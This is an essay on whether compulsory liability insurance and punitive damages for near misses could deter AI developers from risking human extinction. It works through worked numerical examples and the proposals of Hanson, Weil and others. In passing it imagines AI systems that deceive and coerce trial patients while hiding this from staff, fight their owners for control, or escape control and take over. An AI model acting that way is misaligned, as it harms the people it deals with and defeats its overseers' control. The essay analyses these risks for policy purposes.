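# Can Compulsory Liability Insurance Reduce the Risk of Human Extinction from AI?

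## How liability and insurance are supposed to make AI developers careful

Under proposals for compulsory liability insurance, companies that train or deploy advanced AI systems would have to pay for the harm those systems do to other people. They could train or deploy a system only if they held insurance that could pay a set amount of damages. Some supporters want the policy to do more than compensate victims. They expect a company that must pay for accidents to take more care, and they think some of that care would also lower extinction-level risk, meaning the chance of an outcome that kills everyone or permanently ends human control. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked this danger with pandemics and nuclear war, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024).

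### Harm to outsiders, and who pays for it

Economists call a harm external when it falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. A factory dumps waste into a river, and the fishermen downstream lose their catch. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the lost fish, so the factory dumps more than it would if it owned the fishery.

Customers have ways to protect themselves. They can cancel a subscription, or write a guarantee into the contract. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist planned with an AI system's help never had a contract with the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance has much less to add for accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, where market pressure already pushes towards care, than for catastrophes that strike outsiders. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,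 which has a commercial interest in the answer.)

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue whoever injured them. Under negligence, the defendant is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Weil explains that if a man runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm he caused, however careful he was. American courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

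The choice of liability rule matters a good deal for AI. Suppose a developer runs all the standard safety tests before a release, and a criminal then gets round the safeguards and uses the system to commit a huge fraud. Weil thinks the victims would probably lose a negligence case, even if the engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) adds that under current law "don't build it" and "don't release it" do not count. Proof is also a problem. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, points out that developers hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices in their own laboratories.

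Money awards also come in two kinds. Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, as when the tiger's owner pays the neighbour's hospital bill and lost wages. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, as when a carmaker that knowingly sold cars with bad brakes pays more than the crash victims lost. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, according to Weil, so a developer that was merely unlucky or ordinarily careless would owe only compensation.

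### One accident, with numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing an accident that would do $100 million of damage to outsiders. The expected harm (size multiplied by probability) is $1 million. An extra month of testing costs $500,000 and would halve the chance of an accident, reducing the expected harm to $500,000.

Without liability, the developer would spend half a million dollars on testing and, leaving reputation aside, get nothing back. It would therefore skip the testing, even at a tenth of the price.

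If the developer is strictly liable and has the money to pay, testing cuts its expected bill from $1 million to $500,000. That saving equals the cost of testing, so the developer breaks even. A developer that minimised its costs would test if testing cost $400,000 but not if it cost $600,000. On these numbers, nobody should want it to test at the higher figure, because the precaution would cost more than the harm it averted. Liability appeals to economists because it leads firms to spend on safety up to the point where another dollar of precaution saves only a dollar of harm, and no regulator has to know in advance which precautions those are. The rest of the example assumes that testing costs $400,000.

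Negligence can produce the same choice. If the victims could prove that reasonable care required the extra month of testing, a developer that skipped it would face the full $1 million in expected damages, while one that did it would owe nothing. But negligence doesn't encourage precautions that no court would examine. For example, suppose that after the testing, a three-month delay would cost the developer $300,000 in lost revenue and cut the remaining chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.1%, averting $400,000 of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would wait, but a developer under negligence would launch, because it has already shown reasonable care and would owe nothing for an accident.

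Strict liability also has a drawback, which critics usually describe as slowing innovation. Weil answers that if the benefits of faster development outweigh the risks, developers and their customers (through higher prices) should be willing to carry on at roughly the same pace. That works when the people who benefit also pay. But if much of the benefit goes to others, as when a rival builds on a published discovery, the developer is liable for all of the harm and collects only part of the gain, so it may hold back more than is best for society.

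### What insurance adds

Now suppose the developer has only $20 million, not enough to pay the full $100 million. It is judgment-proof for the other $80 million, which does not deter it because it cannot pay that part. Its expected bill is only $200,000. Testing would save it $100,000, so it will not spend $400,000 on testing. The economist Robin Hanson proposes compulsory insurance for this reason in *Foom Liability* (2023). People at substantial risk of liability would have to prove that they could pay.

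An insurance requirement of $100 million puts the missing $80 million back into the calculation, but it also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A fully insured developer loses nothing when the accident happens. Its incentive to take care therefore depends on how the insurer sets the premium, the price the developer pays for the policy. The table shows the developer's expected total cost in each case, ignoring the insurer's overheads and profit.

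| Situation | Cost without testing | Cost with testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $400,000 | Skip |
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | Test |
| Strict liability, $20 million in assets, no insurance | $200,000 | $500,000 | Skip |
| Strict liability, full insurance, premium follows risk | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | Test |
| Strict liability, full insurance, flat $1 million premium | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 | Skip |

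If an insurer can see whether a system has been tested, it charges $1 million to cover the untested system and $500,000 to cover the tested one. The developer then has the same incentive to test as it did when it could pay all the damages itself. If the insurer can't tell the two systems apart, it has to charge the same for both, so the developer pays for the testing while the insurer keeps the benefit.

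A deductible, the first part of any loss, which the policyholder pays, helps only a little. With a flat premium and a $20 million deductible, testing saves the developer $100,000, no more than it would save without insurance. The deductible alone would justify the testing only if it reached $80 million, which this developer does not have.

According to Trout, insurers can also monitor policyholders, write safety conditions into the policy, refuse to pay when the policyholder breaks them, or refuse to insure at all. Refusing to insure matters much more when insurance is compulsory, because a developer that no insurer will cover cannot launch. Insurers also sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. In Trout's account, insurance reduces harm on balance if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Scholars agree that they sometimes do, but argue about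 how often and under what conditions.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes nearly flat premiums in insurance against hacking and data theft. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how a company had actually set up its safeguards, and pressure from brokers and clients kept the checks light. Most premiums followed a company's revenue or industry, so a firm that invested in security often got no discount for it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble with AI, because many incidents stay private and experts agree less about which safeguards work.

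In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a large group of insurers, academics and AI researchers, argue that the problem can be solved. They accept that past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months, so they propose that insurers test AI systems directly and use the scores to set prices. This is a sensible answer to the questionnaire problem, but it is still a plan, and they think it will work only if the industry builds much of the necessary infrastructure together.

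### Why insurance needs liability behind it

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder owes. In 2025 a working group advising California on advanced AI suggested in a draft report that encouraging insurance might steer the market towards public safety. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, objected that this depends on liability, which the draft had left out. If developers do not expect to owe anything, they have no reason to buy cover. Requiring them to buy it does not solve the problem, because the price of the policy no longer reflects the harm they might cause.

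Suppose, in the same example, that victims collect in only one accident out of ten. The insurer's expected payout drops from $1 million to $100,000, and testing lowers the premium by $50,000, an eighth of what the testing costs. If a statute frees the developer from liability altogether, an insurer can sell the compulsory $100 million policy to careful and reckless developers alike for little more than the cost of the paperwork.

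PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in 2026 that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from civil liability for catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would instead make developers strictly liable for catastrophes above similar thresholds. But it doesn't require insurance, so a developer with too little money would still be judgment-proof for most of the damage.

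Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes whoever burns the fuel pay for the damage. They prefer liability to a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance, whereas courts can usually trace a harm to a particular system afterwards. This is in slight tension with the case for insurance, because an insurer that sets premiums according to risk has to make much the same estimate that the tax collector could not. The insurer has a reason to estimate well, since it loses its own money when it guesses badly, but that doesn't make the risk easier to measure. Weil and Arnold concede that the difficulty of modelling some of these risks may limit what insurance can do.

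### Who proposed what

The proposals date from 2023, when some researchers were calling for a pause in AI development. Hanson, who thought near-term disaster less likely than many of them did, wanted a policy that would impose little burden if he was right and still help if he was wrong. To guard against "foom", in which an AI improves itself very fast and escapes its owners' control, he proposed strict liability, required insurance, and extra damages that would increase the more an accident resembled foom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, said he could see it helping if it applied worldwide. Peter McCluskey took up the idea and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories carry cover for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, though he gave the plan only a 5% chance of an important safety benefit. In November, Nate Soares argued in *Apocalypse insurance,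 and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) that developers should pay the people they endanger before any catastrophe, since nobody could collect afterwards.

In February 2024, Weil developed the idea into a full legal programme that combined strict liability, punitive damages that reflect harms too large for any insurer to cover, and insurance requirements that rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. That September, Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government act as insurer and charge developers compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk.

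The 2025 proposals mostly addressed who should guarantee that damages are paid. Friedman (2025) proposed making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give each firm a reason to watch the others. In December, Trout proposed a narrow insurance requirement under which a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover a few large companies for catastrophes only.

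In January 2026, Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposed catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and collect interest from the developer. If a catastrophe meets the bond's terms, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Safer developers would pay less interest. Reti and Weil estimate that five large laboratories could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a twentieth of the low end of McCluskey's range. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar instrument but limits it to the misbehaviour of present-day systems. By July, Trout and colleagues were recommending a mix of jointly owned insurers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backing for the largest risks, including loss of control.

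Reti and Weil explicitly claim that their bonds would also make extinction-level outcomes less likely. The worked example cannot support that claim, because it depends on a court that can award $100 million and a living victim to receive it. Weil accepts that nobody can sue over human extinction. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the precautions a developer takes to avoid paying for smaller accidents would also prevent extinction.

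## Why damages after the fact cannot cover extinction

To collect damages, a victim has to survive, find a working court and sue somebody who can pay. Extinction leaves no victims to bring a claim. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil adds that full compensation is also impossible after a disaster that stops the courts from functioning, or when the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay. Damages can exceed that limit in a disaster far short of extinction, such as Weil's example of an accident that kills a million people.

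Some disasters would leave survivors with no way to collect damages. If AI systems permanently took control from humans, for example, survivors might have a strong legal case, but no court could enforce a judgment.

Liability therefore gives a company no financial reason to prevent extinction or the collapse of the courts, and too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages it could not pay in full. The argument that liability is too weak also depends on the premise that these outcomes account for most of the expected harm. Weil accepts most of this argument, so his programme includes punitive damages.

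### The judgment-proof problem

Long before anyone applied the question to AI, economists had worked out what happens when a defendant can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Like the developer with $20 million in the earlier example, he is judgment-proof for the amount he can't pay, here $70,000. An electricity company with $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

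In the model, a person spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm L. Society does best when he minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if he is strictly liable and owns only y, which is less than L, he minimises x + p(x)y instead (assuming he is risk-neutral). He stops when another dollar of care would reduce his expected liability by only a dollar, although it would still reduce the expected harm by L/y dollars. If y is small enough, he takes no care at all. A developer with $20 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm would therefore stop when another dollar of safety spending would still prevent $5 of expected harm.

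Negligence works better than strict liability in this model, because a developer that takes due care owes no damages under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes damages less likely. In the earlier example, the $400,000 of testing would be worth paying for under strict liability only if the developer had at least $80 million to lose. Under negligence, $40 million would be enough.

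*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply, ranks the rules in the opposite order when care takes money rather than effort. Victims can't recover money in a bankruptcy that the company has already spent on testing, so testing effectively costs the company slightly less than it spends. Trout reports Shavell's answer that this effect hardly matters when accidents are rare. In the example, the effect lowers the $80 million threshold to $79.6 million. The choice of rule makes no difference for extinction, since no court would award anything under either.

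Insurance could cover the difference between what people own and the harm they might do, but Shavell shows that they have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for damages he would otherwise escape. In the model, someone who doesn't mind risk never buys insurance against harm greater than his assets, and someone who dislikes risk buys it only if he has enough to lose. This is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory. But Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the requirement may keep people with little money out of worthwhile activities. A small AI company might be unable to afford the cover even if its system would do more good than harm.

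### How much a developer and its insurers could pay

An insurance requirement can raise the amount of damages that can be paid only as far as insurers can pay. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the largest policies at around $10 billion, whereas his original paper assumed that insurers might cover as much as $1 trillion. He suggested starting with a low figure and letting developers prove that they could buy more, such as a $100 billion policy.

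In December 2025, Trout estimated that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, were worth a few billion dollars, and that a company holding several might have $20 billion of coverage at most. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital they hold beyond what they owe, but the same money has to be available for claims on every house, car and factory they insure.

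AI developers carry much less cover than this. Insurance Journal (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person said even that figure was too high, and everyone agreed that it fell far short of the copyright claims against the company. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so its cover was at most 0.5% of that sum. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, and that Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

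Existing policies might not cover a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one error, however many people sue over it.

The developers' own money now matters more than their insurance. Trout judged from their mid-2025 finances that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a sudden $20 billion bill. Anthropic, with revenue of about $2 billion a year, would probably have had to find new investors to pay it. But Anthropic soon had much more money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

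That would pay a $100 billion claim, at least on paper. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. These include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. After a disaster, suppliers might compete with victims for the same cash, and new investors would have good reason not to invest. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, might be able to cover a catastrophe of this size.

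However, a company's owners can lose more than its victims can collect. Press reports cited in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A disaster that destroyed the company would cost shareholders all of that, even if victims received only a small part of what it owed them.

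Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring such losses of future profit, and concludes, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, and thinks the race for market share matters more. That is a guess about two people, but the valuations support part of it. The richest developers already have a great deal to lose from a $20 billion accident, so compulsory cover of that size would add little to their incentives, though it would add more for smaller companies.

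### What a life is worth

Comparing deaths with money requires a dollar value for each death. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan used $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Weil agreed that this was the right order of magnitude, but said courts tend to award less because they generally don't count what a life was worth to the person who lost it.

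At $10 million per death, a $10 billion policy covers about 1,000 deaths, and OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage covers 30. Damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion, about nine times the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers.

The $10 million value of a life comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Nobody would agree to die for that amount. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) uses a similar value of about $9 million, but stresses that no payment can compensate someone who has died, so policy on fatal risks should concentrate on preventing the deaths.

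### The size of the gap

Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, a 0.1% chance of doing $100 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The developer is strictly liable and can pay up to $100 billion. These probabilities are invented to illustrate the calculation, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Outcome | Chance | Harm | Expected harm | What the developer expects to pay |
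|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accident | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion | $0 |
| Total | | | $80.11 billion | $110 million |

The developer expects to pay 0.14% of the harm it risks. This result doesn't depend on the table's $80 quadrillion figure, which is hard to take seriously as a price for the human race. The system exposes each of 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If avoiding that risk is worth $10 to each of them, the risk costs $80 billion.

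Raising the amount a developer can pay helps only up to a point. With $300 million of insurance and no other money, the developer would expect to pay $3.3 million. With $20 billion it would expect to pay $30 million, and with $100 billion, $110 million. Any further increase would add nothing, because the only harm left uncovered is extinction, and nobody could collect for it. A requirement to hold $100 billion of cover could therefore multiply a poor developer's expected bill by 33 and still leave out almost all of the expected harm.

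The $10 is an American figure, and people in poorer countries would pay less. If the average were $1, the extinction risk would cost $8 billion and the developer would expect to pay 1.4% of the total. Counting the future generations who would never be born would lower the share further, perhaps greatly.

The share of the expected harm that a developer would expect to pay depends most on the probability of extinction. If that probability were one in a billion, the share would be 58%, and ordinary liability would be a fairly good incentive. At one in a thousand, it would be little more than a millionth. Anyone who supports the policy mainly because of extinction presumably thinks the risk is much larger than one in a billion, in which case liability would cover very little of the expected harm.

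### Could liability supply a tenth of the right incentive?

McCluskey knew about this weakness when he endorsed liability in 2023. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that liability would provide one tenth of the optimal incentive, which is about 70 times the share in the example.

For the developer to pay at least a tenth of the expected harm, the uncollectable harm could be at most nine times the harm it could pay for. With an expected bill of $110 million, the expected harm from extinction could be no more than $990 million, which implies a chance of extinction of at most about one in 81 million. If that chance stayed at one in a million, the expected bill would have to be almost $9 billion, roughly equivalent to a 9% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If it were above about one in 89,000, even a certain $100 billion catastrophe would not be enough. Liability could not come close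 to covering a tenth of the expected harm from the systems McCluskey was worried about, which he would give a 5% chance of killing everyone.

His guess is easier to defend if it refers to safety spending. Suppose every $50 million spent on safety halves the chance of all three outcomes in the table. The first $50 million saves the developer $55 million in expected damages, so the developer spends it. The next $50 million would save only $27.5 million, so the developer stops there. Society would benefit from further spending through the tenth halving, which still prevents $78 million of expected harm. The developer therefore spends $50 million, one tenth of the $500 million it should spend.

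If each halving of the extinction risk cost $10 million, the developer would pay for three of the twelve halvings worth having, which would remove seven-eighths of the risk. If each cost $100 million, it would pay for none, although nine would be worth having. A weak financial incentive can therefore still produce a lot of safety when the first precautions are cheap, but only if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent extinction, which is an assumption of this example. A developer that spends a tenth of the right amount also leaves half of the extinction risk in place, whereas spending the full $500 million would leave less than a thousandth.

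### A good bet for the company and a bad one for the world

In the AXRP interview, Weil describes a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. If the company is worth $2 trillion and would lose all of it in the disaster, its expected loss is only $2 million, so a company that considered only money would go ahead.

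The same risk costs the world $80 billion at $10 million per life. If the company's profit were the only benefit, the world would be $30 billion worse off. Weil treats the bet as bad for the world, but he leaves out what customers and others would gain from a successful system. If success were worth more than $60 billion to them, the bet would be good for the world too. That is quite possible for a system that earns its owner $100 billion.

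The company would make the same choice even if the risk were much higher. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $800 billion, and the system would need to be worth at least $1.5 trillion to other people for the world to break even. The company's own expected loss would rise only from $2 million to $20 million, which is still trivial compared with a $50 billion gain.

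The same problem affects decisions about delay. Weil says a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should wait, perhaps six months, until researchers have better tools for understanding what goes on inside AI systems. Suppose waiting would cost the company $2.5 billion and halve the risk. That would reduce the world's expected loss by $40 billion but the company's by only $1 million, so the company would not wait.

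### Developers would die too

The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason for caution besides lawsuits. For this reason, McCluskey wasn't much worried that DeepMind would train a system it believed had a 5% chance of killing everyone. He was more concerned about developers who were overconfident about safety.

This reply is persuasive when the risk is 5%. Few people would accept a 5% chance of death for themselves and their families to earn more money. The usual figure of $10 million per life is no guide to risks this large, because it is based on much smaller ones.

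The reply fails for small risks. A person would pay about $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. If a company had 5,000 employees, and each had four close relatives, all 25,000 people together would pay $250,000 to avoid that risk. Even if they valued their lives a thousand times more highly than other people do, the total would be $250 million, a small fraction of the $50 billion expected gain in Weil's example. Weil argues in the AXRP interview that destroying the world is bad for the developer, but orders of magnitude less bad than it is for everyone else.

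Many possible levels of risk also lie between one in a million and one in twenty. A founder might, for example, accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in exchange for a fortune and a place in history. If he does, 8 billion other people face the same risk, most of them without any share of the fortune.

Competition further weakens fear of death as a deterrent. A developer that expects a rival to build the same system may think that everyone faces about the same danger even if it holds back. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that advanced AI has a 10% to 25% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Anthropic has kept building advanced AI, so a person can take the danger seriously, expect to share in it, and still see good reasons to go ahead. This doesn't prove that Amodei is reckless, because his estimate covers AI as a whole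 rather than any single release, and he may believe that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders.

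## Damages for near misses that reflect what could have happened

Nobody could sue after human extinction, but a system dangerous enough to cause it may first hurt people on a smaller scale. If such an accident could have been far worse, Hanson and Weil both want courts to treat it as a near miss and make the developer pay damages for the larger danger as well as the actual harm. The developer would then pay while it still had money and the courts still worked.

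Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, illustrates the idea with a drug trial. A company tells an AI system to recruit patients for a risky new drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system lies to some, coerces others, and hides this from the staff. The patients fall ill and sue. Compensatory damages would pay only for their injuries. But the company had unknowingly deployed a deceptive system, and Weil argues that it could not have been confident that the deception would stop at one trial.

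The scheme assumes that near misses are fairly common and that preventing them also makes extinction less likely. Even if both are true, a court still has to set damages for a disaster that never happened. Hanson and Weil offer different formulas for doing that.

### Why charge more than the harm done

Economists already had a reason to make some defendants pay more than the harm they caused. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a factory does $1 million of damage each time it secretly dumps waste, and the authorities catch it one time in four. If it pays $1 million when caught, dumping costs it $250,000 on average. To make the average cost equal the harm, it has to pay $4 million when caught. In general, total damages should equal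 the harm divided by the probability of having to pay.

That rule can't be applied to extinction, because the probability of having to pay is zero. Hanson and Weil instead attach the charge to a near miss. The drug company would pay extra for a disaster that never took place, unlike the factory, which pays extra for waste it dumped on other occasions.

### Hanson's formula

Hanson reasons in *Foom Liability* that foom requires so many specific things to go wrong that there should be many more accidents in which only some of them do. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, for instance, or break free of its owners but lack the abilities to do much damage. He wants the damages to rise as the miss gets closer, and sets them at

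D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the developer owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. Lawmakers would choose both. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent, pursuing goals through its own actions
- it could do a wide range of tasks
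- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Suppose an accident does $50 million of harm and lawmakers have set M at $10 million and F at 3. If none of the conditions contributed, the developer owes $60 million. Each condition that contributed triples that amount, so four bring it to $4.86 billion and all eight to about $394 billion. The table also shows the results for two other values of F.

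| Conditions that contributed (N) | F = 2 | F = 3 | F = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 4 | $960 million | $4.86 billion | $15.4 billion |
| 8 | $15.4 billion | $394 billion | $3.9 trillion |

M matters when a system does something alarming but hurts hardly anyone. Suppose a system met all eight conditions but did only $1,000 of damage before its owners shut it down. With F at 3, they would owe about $65.6 billion, compared with $6.6 million without M.

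Hanson hoped that people who disagree about foom would only have to settle M and F. But raising F from 2 to 4 makes the largest award in the table 256 times bigger, so they would presumably disagree about F instead.

Some of the conditions are also becoming common. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the models behind today's leading systems as useful in many fields and increasingly able to act as agents. If those two features contributed to a $50 million accident, the developer would owe $540 million, even if the system had never deceived anyone or resisted its owners.

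### Weil's formula

Weil starts from the size of the risk. He wants a developer to expect to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause, including harm from uninsurable risks. Those are risks of harm above the payable limit (the most that a developer and its insurers could in practice pay), or of harm that leaves no working courts. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), each plaintiff receives punitive damages of

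S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff |
| N | Expected harm from the uninsurable risks the developer created |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages |
| CT | All the harm from the system that courts can compensate |
| EP | How far preventing this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the compensable harms |

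N is a sum of money here, whereas in Hanson's formula it counts conditions.

Suppose 100 patients in the drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. N is then $2 billion. Each patient suffered 1% of the compensable harm and so receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

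That is a large reward for a $100,000 injury, and it might tempt people to provoke a dangerous system into hurting them slightly. But the damages can deter the developer even if the plaintiffs don't receive all of the money. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) suggests diverting part of it to an AI safety fund, and Hanson later added that he would want the excess to go to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims.

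EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how much one thing changes when another does. If precautions that halve the expected harm to the patients also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Suppose the same system also made billing errors that cost other people $10 million. Preventing deception would greatly reduce the larger danger, so its elasticity is 0.9, while preventing billing errors would reduce it only a little, so the elasticity for billing errors is 0.1. The average elasticity is 0.5. The drug trial patients would share $1.8 billion in punitive damages, and the victims of the billing errors would share $200 million.

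The elasticities divide the $2 billion between the two groups but do not change the total. If they were 0.009 and 0.001, the awards would be the same, although preventing either accident would then barely reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil said, in reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The formula does not impose that limit, because it uses only the ratio between the elasticities.

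An advantage of fixing the total is that a developer could lower its punitive damages only by making a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and it would benefit from doing so even if small accidents remained just as common. Halving its billing errors, for example, would reduce the compensation it paid but not the punitive damages. But a developer that prevented every accident anyone could sue over would owe nothing, no matter how dangerous its system was.

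N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then use tests to estimate whether it is capable of causing each one and how likely it would be to do so if it could. For example, they might find a 1% chance that a system could cause extinction and, if it could, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would. The combined risk is one in a million, which makes N $80 billion at $10 million per life. If the developer's expert put the second probability at one in ten million, N would be $80 million. Weil regards the sum over all listed catastrophes as a minimum, because the experts might have missed some.

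The jury would have to estimate the risk as it looked when the developer trained or released the system. Weil says the accident can help experts decide which dangers to examine, but should not change their estimates of how likely those dangers were. He also says lawsuits have the advantage that juries will have seen how the system failed. The two claims are compatible if the failure only helps to show what the developer knew or should have known, but a jury that has just heard how an AI system deceived a hundred patients may find it hard to use the failure only for that purpose.

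### When only some risks lead to a lawsuit

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines an accident that could have gone much worse. The system had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people, and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. If every developer that took these risks ended up in court, an award of $81 billion would charge each of them the right amount.

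But some dangerous systems will never have a near miss, and some victims will not sue. If only one such risk in ten led to a lawsuit, an $81 billion award would cost developers $8.1 billion on average. Polinsky and Shavell's rule would then require an award of $810 billion.

Weil's formula can produce either figure. He defines CT as the compensable harm that people should expect from the system, but also says that courts could estimate it from the harm actually done. Suppose the near miss would do $10 million of harm and has a one-in-ten chance of happening and reaching court. The expected compensable harm is $1 million, so CP/CT is 10 and the award is $810 billion, which gives the developer the right incentive. If the court uses the $10 million of actual harm instead, CP/CT is 1 and the award is $81 billion, which is too little.

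But it could not pay $810 billion. The table, which leaves out compensation for the near miss itself, shows what happens if at most $100 billion can be paid.

| Chance that the risk leads to a lawsuit | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay | Share of the $81 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $81 billion | $81 billion | 100% |
| 50% | $162 billion | $50 billion | 62% |
| 10% | $810 billion | $10 billion | 12% |
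| 1% | $8.1 trillion | $1 billion | 1.2% |

Covering 12% of the expected harm would still be a great improvement on the 0.14% that compensatory damages covered in the earlier example with the same risk of extinction. It is also slightly more than the 10% that McCluskey guessed.

The incentive would be weaker than the 12% suggests, though. Suppose the developer spends money on research that halves both risks but leaves near misses just as common. The right award falls from $810 billion to about $405 billion, but the developer still pays $100 billion because it is judgment-proof above that amount, just as it was with compensatory damages. It would have to cut the risks by almost nine-tenths before it saved anything. Yet halving the chance of a lawsuit would save it $5 billion, even if the risk of extinction stayed the same.

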